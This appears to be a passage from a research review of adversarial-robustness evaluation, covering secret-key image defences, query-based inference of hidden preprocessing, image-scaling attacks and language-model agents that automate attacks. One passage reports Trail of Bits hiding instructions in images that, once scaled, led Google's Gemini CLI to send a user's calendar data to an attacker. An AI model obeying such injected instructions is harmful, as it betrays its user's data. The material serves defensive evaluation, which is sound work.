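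The classifier works well only on images scrambled with the key used in its training, so the defender must retrain it whenever the key changes. The defence therefore affects training as well as test-time processing. On CIFAR-10, the three versions with 4 by 4 blocks have clean accuracy between 91.84% and 93.41%, compared with 95.45% for a standard model.

AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker has stolen the weights and knows the algorithm but not the key. An earlier version of the work, *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), simulated this attacker by shuffling the image with a random key, running PGD on the result and undoing the shuffle. The later paper adds several attacks. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused the model to misclassify.

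| Attack without the key | Pixel Shuffling | Bit Flipping | FFX Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the attacker's own key | 3.30% | 4.64% | 1.96% |
| Random search, checked on one image | 3.80% | 3.50% | 1.70% |
| Random search, checked on a batch | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
| Step-by-step search | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |
| Gradients combined over 30 keys | 1.70% | 1.58% | 5.24% |
| Substitute model with the attacker's key | 5.07% | 1.49% | 6.41% |

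The step-by-step search starts with a random key, swaps two entries at a time and keeps a swap if the classifier's accuracy on 128 images improves. This broke Bit Flipping, presumably because a nearly correct key works nearly as well as the correct one, so rising accuracy leads the search towards it. The search went through all 1,128 pairs of entries ten times, so it needed only about 11,000 trials, although Bit Flipping has 32 trillion possible keys. Pixel Shuffling, with about $10^{61}$ keys, withstood this particular search.

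Smaller blocks allow far fewer keys. With blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, Bit Flipping has only 924 possible keys, so an attacker could try them all within the 20,000 queries that AprilPyone and Kiya allow for a random search.

Some of the simulated attackers were weaker than they seem. The single-image search stopped as soon as a key produced one correct answer. If the classifier guesses at random among ten classes under a wrong key, about one wrong key in ten will produce a correct answer, so the search would usually have ended early with a useless key.

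The tests with query attacks have a more serious gap. AprilPyone and Kiya ran these attacks with the wrong key, because their threat model assumes the attacker can't get answers computed with the right one. But in one of the two arrangements they propose, the provider stores the key and applies it to incoming images. An attacker who can query such a service gets answers computed with the right key, and a query attack can use them without knowing the key. The success rates of 5.3% or less that they report for query attacks on 4 by 4 blocks don't apply to this case.

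### Going round the key

*An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) repeats the claim that adversarial attacks become ineffective as long as the key stays secret. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022), Rusu, Calian and colleagues refuted this claim for Pixel Shuffling by attacking it without trying to recover the key.

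The attack exploits what the stolen classifier has already learned about shuffled images. The attacker freezes the classifier $f$, puts a new network $h_\psi$ in front of it, and trains only the new network on ordinary labelled images:

$$\min_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(h_\psi(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Once $f(h_\psi(\cdot))$ classifies normal images correctly, $h_\psi$ stands in for the secret shuffle. The attacker runs PGD on this combination and submits the resulting images to the real system. The attack requires the weights and the training data, and Rusu's group assume the attacker has both.

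In their test, the shuffling defence had 96.98% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. When the perturbation's Euclidean length was limited to 0.5, other attacks without the key had left robust accuracy at 69%, but the bypass again reduced it to 0%. Shuffling within a block is a linear operation that a single convolutional layer can reproduce, which may explain why the defence failed completely. Bit Flipping is just as simple to reproduce. FFX's lookup table should be harder to reproduce, but that doesn't show that it would withstand the bypass.

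Rusu's group also designed a keyed defence, LINAC, which resisted the bypass better. For each image, LINAC fits a small network that predicts a pixel's colour from its position. It stops the fitting early and passes the network's internal activations to the classifier in place of the colours. A 64-bit key determines the starting weights and the order in which the fitting uses the pixels. With the correct key, clean accuracy is 93.08%. Across the 100,000 random keys the group tried, accuracy averaged about 30% and never exceeded 57%.

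Guessing the key had failed, so the attackers computed perturbations on other models and transferred them to LINAC. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Where the attacker computes the perturbation | LINAC's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ordinary classifier | 81.91% |
| Ten LINAC classifiers with the attacker's own keys | 75.64% |
| Ten classifiers behind a modified LINAC that is easier to differentiate | 51.17% |
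| One adversarially trained classifier | 39.20% |
| All 23 source models, including a second adversarially trained one | 37.04% |
| Bypass network | 35.32% |

Training ten copies with guessed keys was a much less effective attack than using one adversarially trained classifier unrelated to LINAC. An evaluator who tried only the attacks in the first two rows would have estimated the key's protection at about twice what remained after the other attacks.

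In these figures, an image counts as broken if any of the perturbations works. With 23 source models and four types of attack, reaching 37.04% can take up to 92 altered versions of an image. The bypass is slightly more effective and uses a single source model. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that LINAC is robust. An image that survives the bypass may still fall to a transfer attack, so even 35.32% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

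Neither method carries over easily to a frozen CLIP. AprilPyone and Kiya explain that earlier preprocessing defences failed partly because their output resembled their input, which let attackers approximate the gradients. Their own scrambling avoids this, but it works only because they train the classifier on scrambled images. CLIP was trained on ordinary images, so any preprocessing used with its unchanged weights has to produce something close to an ordinary image. The outputs under different secret settings will therefore tend to resemble each other and the original image. A defender can change a filter's width in seconds, but an adversarial image that still fools the model across many widths may well fool it at the new width too.

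### Learning the operation from the answers

Keeping an ordinary preprocessing step secret is difficult if the attacker can query the system. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, consider an attacker who sees only the top label and has no copy of the model. Their method infers how the system resizes, crops or compresses images:

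1. Find two images that get different answers. Mix and average them repeatedly until they differ in a single pixel, by a single brightness level, and still get different answers. This takes about 40 queries.
2. Guess an operation, such as cropping the image to its central 224 by 224 pixels.
3. Change both images in a way that the guessed operation would erase. For a crop, this means repainting the border.
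4. Submit the changed pair. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same pixels as before, so neither answer can change. If it is wrong, at least one answer probably will, because the pair sits right at the decision boundary.
5. Repeat with other changes until the chance of accepting a wrong guess is no more than 1%.

The researchers tested this on image classifiers from Hugging Face, a public model-sharing platform, where they could check their conclusions against the published settings. Each experiment used ten randomly chosen models.

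| What the attacker has to find out | Queries (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Resizing, from a short list of common settings | 48.7 ± 6.8 |
| Central crop of any size | 52.0 ± 1.3 |
| JPEG quality between 50 and 100 | 70.0 ± 22.8 |
| Resizing to any size between 200 and 800 pixels | 632 ± 543 |

The attacker uses most of the queries in the first three rows to build the pair. The first and last rows show that an attacker can discover a common resizing setting more than ten times faster than an unusual one. If the system applies several operations, the attacker can treat the later ones as part of the classifier and infer each in turn.

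Sitawarin and colleagues also measured how much this knowledge helps the attacker. They ran a label-only attack on a standard ImageNet classifier with 5,000 queries per image and recorded the average Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to cause a misclassification. A shorter perturbation means a stronger attack. Without preprocessing, the average length was 3.6.

| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
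|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, keeping only some pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Round to 16 brightness levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

When the system shrinks a large image by discarding pixels, an attacker who doesn't know this puts most of the perturbation on pixels that the classifier never receives. An attacker who does know changes only the pixels that are kept, and does about as well as against the unprotected classifier. For rounding and JPEG, an attacker who knew about the preprocessing needed a smaller change than for the unprotected classifier. These two operations may therefore introduce a weakness, which keeping them secret hides.

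In tests of targeted attacks, the perturbation stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries, so running the unaware attack for longer didn't close the gap. Knowing the preprocessing helped less when several operations were chained. Against resizing, cropping and JPEG together, a targeted attack needed a perturbation of length 153.7 when the attacker knew the preprocessing and 283.1 when they didn't. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports a similar result for systems that resize their inputs. Most defences of the resizing step were ineffective against a label-only attack designed around it.

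Fifty queries are 1% of the 5,000 that the attack uses on one image, and 632 are 13%. The attacker also needs to do this first step only once per system. Published results for a query attack that ignores the preprocessing may therefore mostly reflect the lack of this step. For example, *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) combines many transformations, each with its own trained classifier. It reports that a query attack on this system leaves perturbations 0.35 to 15.45 times larger than one on the undefended model. To interpret this gap, a reader would need to know how much of it remains when the attack accounts for the transformations.

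### Where inference gets harder

Guess-and-check works only if the attacker can list the candidates and find different images that the guessed operation makes identical. Pixel Shuffling loses no information, so different images always remain different and the method fails. A cryptographic hash function also resists it, because such functions are designed to make finding two inputs with the same output impractical. Sitawarin and colleagues add that small amounts of random noise impede all the label-only attacks known at the time. Such noise may keep the preprocessing secret even when it does little to stop an attacker who has the weights.

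In the CLIP papers, the attacker has the weights and can therefore identify the defence faster, by running every candidate defence on a private copy of the model and looking for images on which the candidates disagree. If the defences are deterministic and each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, three queries identify one of eight defences and ten identify one of 1,000 settings. A random defence requires repeated queries, but the number of candidates still falls quickly.

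By the same arithmetic, 203 yes-or-no answers hold enough information to identify one Pixel Shuffling key. But searching $10^{61}$ keys for questions that divide them evenly takes too much computation to be practical, which keeps such a key safe. It is no longer safe if a shortcut like the step-by-step search exists, and an attacker who uses the bypass doesn't need the key.

### Limits, labels and new keys

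When all users face the same hidden preprocessing, a query limit protects it only if the limit covers the combined queries of everyone who might pool their answers. Identifying an unusual resizing step takes 632 queries on average, so 32 accounts with 20 queries each can collect enough. Identifying which of eight known defences is in use takes so few queries that almost no limit could prevent it and still leave the service useful.

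Whether an operator can enforce a limit on attempts depends on what an attacker risks by failing. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes an intruder who wears patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance, where each failed attempt risks arrest. If the system is on sale, however, the intruder can buy a copy and practise at home. Someone trying to get a fake image past an online detector can upload versions from many anonymous accounts without risking arrest.

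Returning a label without scores is not enough. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an attack that needs only the final decision. It starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it, keeping only changes that leave the answer wrong. The attack that exposed Anti-Adversary also used only labels, as does the inference method of Sitawarin and colleagues. To hide an ordinary preprocessing operation, the system would have to withhold or randomise its answers, at least for suspicious series of queries. Searching for a boundary pair requires submitting dozens of related images. A defender could watch for these, but an attacker could spread them across accounts.

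Changing the secret can make an attacker's knowledge obsolete. Goodfellow argues for models that keep changing after deployment, because an attacker can repeat any mistake that a fixed model makes. A classifier with a 2% error rate makes its first mistake after about 50 ordinary images on average, and the attacker can then keep reusing that image. But changing the secret helps only if the defender does it before the attacker has learned the current one, and if old adversarial images fail under the new one. For common preprocessing steps, the defender would have to change them about every 50 queries. For a scrambling key, each change requires training another classifier.

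### A test for the secret

Comparing attacks with and without the secret gives a useful estimate of the secret's value only if the attack without it is strong. LINAC appeared to keep 82% accuracy against attacks transferred from an ordinary classifier but 35% against the bypass, and neither attacker had the key. An evaluator should therefore withhold only the key. The attacker should get the weights if they are public, training images for a bypass network, a list of candidate operations that includes "no defence", and adversarially trained models from which to transfer attacks.

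The attacker should also be able to query the real system, which uses the correct key, up to the limit that the operator would enforce. They can use those queries to identify the hidden operation or to attack the system directly. The evaluator then reports robust accuracy for several query limits, along with how many altered versions of each image the attacker may submit. If accuracy falls after 50 queries to the level measured against an attacker with full knowledge, the secret protects only against attackers who send fewer than 50.

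To test the effect of changing keys, the evaluator builds adversarial images under one key and submits them under others. An unattacked copy of each image must go through the same operation, because the operation itself can cause errors that would otherwise be blamed on the attack. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) reports that JPEG compression alone made one detector miss almost every fake image.

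Results for a single key may also be due to chance, so the evaluator should repeat the test with new keys. Even if an attack fails on 30 randomly drawn keys, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of weak keys is still nearly one in ten.

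## Judging whether the assumption holds for a deployed system

Withholding information from the attacker in a test makes sense only if real attackers would lack it too. The CLIP papers assume that the attacker has the weights but doesn't know the test-time operations. Whether this matches a deployed system depends on where the model runs, where it came from and what outsiders can see, so a defence that protects one product may fail in another.

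### Seven questions about the system

An operator can check the assumption by answering the following questions for each group that might attack the system or help an attacker, including the public, customers, suppliers, and current and former staff.

1. Weights. Can they get the file, or work out which public model it came from? If the operator fine-tuned a public model, they know the weights approximately.
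2. Preprocessing code. Can they read it or guess it? This covers ordinary resizing, cropping and compression as well as the defence.
3. Settings and keys. How many plausible values does each have, and how quickly could the operator change a value that leaked?
4. Answers. Do they see scores, a label, a delayed consequence or nothing at all?
5. Attempts. How many inputs can they submit before someone stops them, counting every account they could open?
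6. Rehearsal. Can they practise on a copy, where attempts are unlimited and nobody is watching?
7. Cost of failure. What does a failed attempt cost the attacker, and what does a successful one cost the operator?

Outsiders who can't read the code may still infer an operation from the system's answers. The operator should treat the operation as secret only if outsiders can't collect enough answers to identify it. If staff know a setting that the public doesn't, the operator needs a separate robustness figure for each group.

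Some systems reveal very little through their answers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's multi-layered spam detection. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as floods of queries. The final decision combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message affected the decision.

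Reducing the seven answers to one standard label can lose detail. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system, and counts adaptive attacks as white-box. Its grey-box attackers may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

By these definitions, the attacker in the CLIP papers is grey-box. But for white-box evasion attacks, NIST requires full knowledge only of the architecture and weights, which this attacker has. None of NIST's grey-box examples describes an attacker who has the whole model but lacks a test-time operation. An operator who follows the taxonomy could therefore use either label, and should also report the seven answers.

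### What operators say outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), and asked what third parties could access in one of each respondent's projects.

| What third parties can reach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Send inputs and see outputs | 32.8% |
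| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Send inputs only | 7.4% |
| Everything except the weights | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |

Another 25.1% skipped at least one of the questions, and the table leaves out combinations below 1.5%. In the most common pattern, outsiders see the system's answers but don't have its weights. An attacker who has the weights can stay unaware of a defence only if they never see the answers. The combination of known weights, accepted inputs and hidden outputs is too rare to appear in the table.

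The survey probably undercounts attackers who know the weights. Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tune third-party models, and only 24.3% said they use none. Someone who runs a public model on a private server may well answer that outsiders can't access the model, even though anyone can download the same weights.

When asked how many queries they allow, 36.5% of respondents said none, about 15.5% said fewer than 100, and about 29% said 100 or more, including 15.6% with no limit. An attacker needs about 50 queries to identify a common resizing setting, so roughly two thirds of the systems that accept queries allow enough for this. Grosse and colleagues advise against basing a security assessment on a query limit, because operators can easily change it.

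Grosse's group asked the most relevant question, how secret the input encoding was on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers formed a bell curve around 50 and contained too little information to use. How often operators manage to keep their preprocessing secret remains unmeasured. The sample also leans towards Europe and North America, has a margin of error of about six points, and excludes people who work only with services such as ChatGPT.

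### Three kinds of deployment

The seven questions have quite different answers depending on where the model runs.

| | Public model, private defence | Product on users' devices | Closed model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | anyone can download them | on the device, perhaps encrypted | on the provider's servers |
| Test-time operations | on the operator's server | in the device's software | on the provider's servers, but they affect every answer |
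| Rehearsal | on the plain model with guessed defences | on the real system | on substitute models |
| Attempts | as many as the operator allows | unlimited | limited by price and monitoring |
| Easier to learn | weights | operations, by a small margin | operations |

The assumption in the CLIP papers fits the first column. In the second, the attacker already has something that the assumption rules out. In the third, the assumption reverses which of the two secrets the attacker knows.

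### A public model with a private defence

An attacker can use a public model's weights only after working out which model the operator runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can take little effort. Google had published Magika, a model that identifies file types, and also used it in Gmail to decide which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment. The researchers guessed that Gmail ran the published version. With Google's permission, they sent several files through Gmail and found that it behaved the same way as the published model.

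Magika's preprocessing was public too. It reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file. Knowing both the weights and this step, the researchers could compute which bytes to alter. Changing 13 bytes, without breaking the file, made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats. They also got a malicious PDF delivered to a second account of their own. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and they had to get past other checks that don't involve Magika, so the test doesn't show how often malware would get through.

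Google then needed to keep something about the model secret from attackers, and the simplest option was to retrain Magika and keep the new weights private. An attacker who trained one substitute model and changed ten bytes fooled the retrained version 35% of the time, compared with 90% when attacking the actual weights. Training more substitutes made the attack nearly as effective as before. Nasr and colleagues found that randomisation and other standard techniques did little to reduce the attack's success, so they developed their own defence, in which the operator keeps a small set of secrets. Against this defence, an attacker with ample resources who changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

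Gmail's production model now differs from the published one. An operator who can't retrain can't change the model this way, and can hide only the test-time operations. Hiding them works best when outsiders never see the system's outputs. Suppose a research group uses CLIP to filter images collected from the web and publishes neither the filter's decisions nor the filtered collection. People who post altered images can't tell whether they fooled the filter, so they have no results from which to infer the defence.

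Even this group should not assume that attackers are unaware of defences in general. Alongside the full-knowledge attack, it should test with images built to work against plain CLIP and several published defences at once, without letting the attacker query the system. If the filter returns its decisions to users, the evaluator has to allow queries as well.

### A product on users' devices

When a company ships a model inside a phone app or a camera, the buyer receives the weights, the preprocessing code and the settings. The company can encrypt the weights or keep them in protected hardware. But the preprocessing code often runs as ordinary software before the image reaches that hardware, so it may be slightly easier to extract than the weights.

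Anyone who buys the device can test attacks on the real system, including any defence the manufacturer added. They can query it without limit and fail without consequence. If the defence is random, the buyer can't predict how it will behave on the next query, but can measure how often an adversarial image succeeds before using it against someone else's device. Results for an attacker unaware of the defence are therefore of little use here, and the evaluator should start by assuming an attacker with full knowledge.

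A secret key helps only if every device has its own, because a buyer who extracts a shared key has the key to every device. Even with separate keys, a buyer who takes one device apart knows everything about the victim's device except its key, so the evaluator should test whether attacks developed against one key also work against another.

Changing the defence also takes longer on devices than on a server, because the manufacturer has to update every device. An attacker can then compare the software before and after the update to see what changed. Many defences would also run too slowly. Some test-time defences slow a model down more than a hundredfold, but in Grosse's survey 35.8% of respondents needed real-time results and only 11% said that time didn't matter.

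### A closed model behind an interface

Here the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and users see only the answers. Preprocessing runs on the same servers, but it affects every answer and usually uses one of a few standard tools. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), three major frameworks scale images with different code: Caffe uses the OpenCV library, PyTorch uses the Pillow library, and TensorFlow uses built-in code. An attacker who guesses the framework therefore has a good first guess at the scaling method.

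Knowing the scaling method can be enough for an attack without any knowledge of the weights. Most image models accept only a small, fixed size. *Decamouflage* (2020) lists nine popular models with this restriction and describes how Xiao and colleagues exploited it in 2019. Write $s$ for the scaling operation, $x$ for a large, innocent-looking image and $x'$ for the small image that the attacker wants the model to receive. The attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the scaled image match:

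$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad s(x+\delta) \approx x'$$

A person looking at the full-size image sees $x$, while the model receives $x'$. The attack is easiest when scaling discards pixels. Shrinking an image this way from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side discards 95% of its pixels, so the attacker has to change only the remaining 5%. Methods that blend neighbouring pixels are also vulnerable if they give some pixels much more weight than others. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) calls preprocessing a critical point that earlier research had overlooked, and refers readers to Quiring and colleagues (2020) for a detailed analysis of the cause.

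Unlike the attacks on CLIP, the scaling attack replaces what the model receives, so the attacker doesn't need to find a weakness in the model. The formula contains $s$ but no $f$, so keeping the weights secret does nothing to prevent it.

Commercial systems are vulnerable too. The security company Trail of Bits hid written instructions in large images that became readable only after scaling (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025). In one demonstration, Google's Gemini command-line tool, which was set to approve actions without asking the user, followed the hidden instructions and sent the user's calendar data to the attacker. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products.

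Trail of Bits first had to find out how each product scaled images, because scaling methods and the libraries that implement them differ. They sent in test patterns and looked for the traces each method leaves, which were typically enough to identify both the method and the library. The write-up shows that outsiders can learn hidden preprocessing in commercial systems, but not how reliably, since it gives no success rates or query counts. Trail of Bits expect the problem to be worse on phones and other small devices, where fixed image sizes and weaker scaling methods are more common, but leave that for future work.

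For an image defence in a closed system, the relevant attacker knows the preprocessing operations but lacks the model's weights. A defence-unaware test instead gives the attacker the weights, which are harder to obtain, and withholds the preprocessing. It may underestimate robustness, because real attackers can't compute gradients on the actual model, or overestimate it, because they can take the preprocessing into account. These attackers can use substitute models, which in the SHIELD re-evaluation worked almost as well as one of the four real classifiers.

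The evaluator should therefore run transfer attacks and query attacks through the known operations. If the provider built the closed model by fine-tuning a public one, the public version is an obvious model to transfer attacks from, and the case becomes more like that of a public model with a private defence.

### Will real attackers bother to adapt?

A defender may object that this demands too much, because real attackers use simple methods and won't design an attack around a particular defence. There is fairly good evidence that attackers use simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

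They also examined phishing pages that a security company's detector had marked as uncertain. Their presentation gives about 9,000 such pages in July 2022, while NIST's account of the study gives 4,600. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a sample of 100 evasive pages, the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. NIST also cites ID.me, a face-recognition service that recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, played deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else.

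Neither search could easily have found a successful gradient attack. The database contains only incidents that someone noticed and reported. The phishing sample contains only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. A strong attack would make the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never reach an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

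Even if the reply is right about attackers, it doesn't support the defence-unaware test. The attacker in that test downloads CLIP, computes gradients and runs PGD, but never checks whether the result works on the target. Someone who crops and blurs a page until it gets through uses no gradients, but their trial and error takes the defence into account because every answer comes from the defended system. The evidence on real attackers therefore favours tests with simple changes and repeated attempts.

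If attackers are unlikely to have gradient access, that can also be a reason not to install the defence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers on network-intrusion detectors can neither obtain gradients nor query the detector, and that most defences against gradient attacks therefore use a lot of resources and achieve little. An image-filter operator who believes the same about their own attackers has little reason to accept the slower processing and lower clean accuracy of a defence against PGD.

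The reply is most persuasive for attacks that aren't aimed at a particular system. If many people alter their pictures with a ready-made tool that targets public CLIP, most of them won't know or care who filters the pictures. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable because such attackers are more common. An operator can reasonably claim that benefit if they specify this type of attacker.

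### When adapting pays

Whether someone will adapt is partly a question of money. Suppose an attacker plans to submit $n$ images. A success is worth $V$, a failure costs $F$, and building an adaptive attack costs $C$. If $q_u$ is the success rate of the unaware attack and $q_a$ that of the adaptive one, adapting pays when

$$n\,(q_a - q_u)\,(V + F) > C$$

A defence that looks stronger in a defence-unaware test gives the attacker more reason to adapt, because $q_u$ is lower. On the six datasets in Su and Balogh's adaptive tests, adapting raised the share of misclassified images by 15 percentage points for TTC and by 72 for ATAC. If a success is worth $10, a failure costs nothing and the adaptive attack costs $1,000 to build, the extra successes cover that cost after about 650 images against TTC and about 140 against ATAC.

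If failure costs enough, people won't attack at all, but a higher cost also makes preparation more worthwhile for anyone who still intends to attack. In the example, if each failure costs $10, adapting pays for itself after about 70 images against ATAC.

The estimate of $C$ should include people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. If $C$ counted only queries, it would be lower for the winning team even though that team took longer.

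Attackers can also reuse each other's work. Once someone publishes working code, later attackers only have to run it. CLIP-MAD, for instance, already works against a range of CLIP defences. An operator who assumes attackers won't make the effort therefore has to consider the most capable person who might publish an attack, as well as the typical attacker.

### Having language models build the attack

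Language models could further reduce the effort an attack takes. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could break published defences without human help. The researchers searched 612,495 preprints for defences against adversarial examples, kept those with public code, and managed to run 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences that had been rewritten as clear exercises for a Google course.

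For each defence, a model could receive the paper, the code, a working version of the defended classifier and 1,000 images. It had to return altered images within a budget, which was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that worked in four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, take a single gradient step, and extend this to PGD. The table shows for how many of the 51 research implementations each model completed each step.

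| Model | Runs | Differentiable | Single step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 6, though a figure caption in the paper gives 9. On the 24 exercises, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. Old software explains many of the failures on the research code, since no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. Without those, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would be 31%.

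The agent also failed at the attack itself when a defence gave a misleading gradient. It never found a way round the gradient, although Athalye's and Croce's groups had broken most of their targets by doing so. In early 2025, then, these agents could automate the routine parts of an adaptive attack but could not diagnose a misleading gradient.

Model fees for the attempts were low, ranging from $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for o1. At the higher price, attacking all 51 defences would cost about $190, or $17 for each of the 11 that the best model broke. These figures leave out computing time and the researchers' work in getting the defences' code to run. For most of the candidate papers, the researchers couldn't get it running even after a few hours. The figures also apply only to an attacker who has the defence's code.

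All five models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what an attacker can automate today. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed new gradient-based attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods on standard benchmarks, and substantially improved existing attacks just by tuning the settings. *Claudini* presents these results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. For language-model safeguards in general, *AutoDojo* (2026) cites a study in which attackers with complete knowledge of the defence and ample resources broke most prompt- and filter-based defences in more than 90% of cases.

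*Claudini* did not test whether agents can break an unfamiliar image defence, so it doesn't replace the scores from *AutoAdvExBench*. But many published evaluations lack patient tuning. Su and Balogh, for example, tried only one weight for the gate term in their attacks on TTC and ATAC, whereas an agent could try hundreds overnight. The agent would need the model's weights and the defence's code, which anyone can supply if the model is public and the defence is published.
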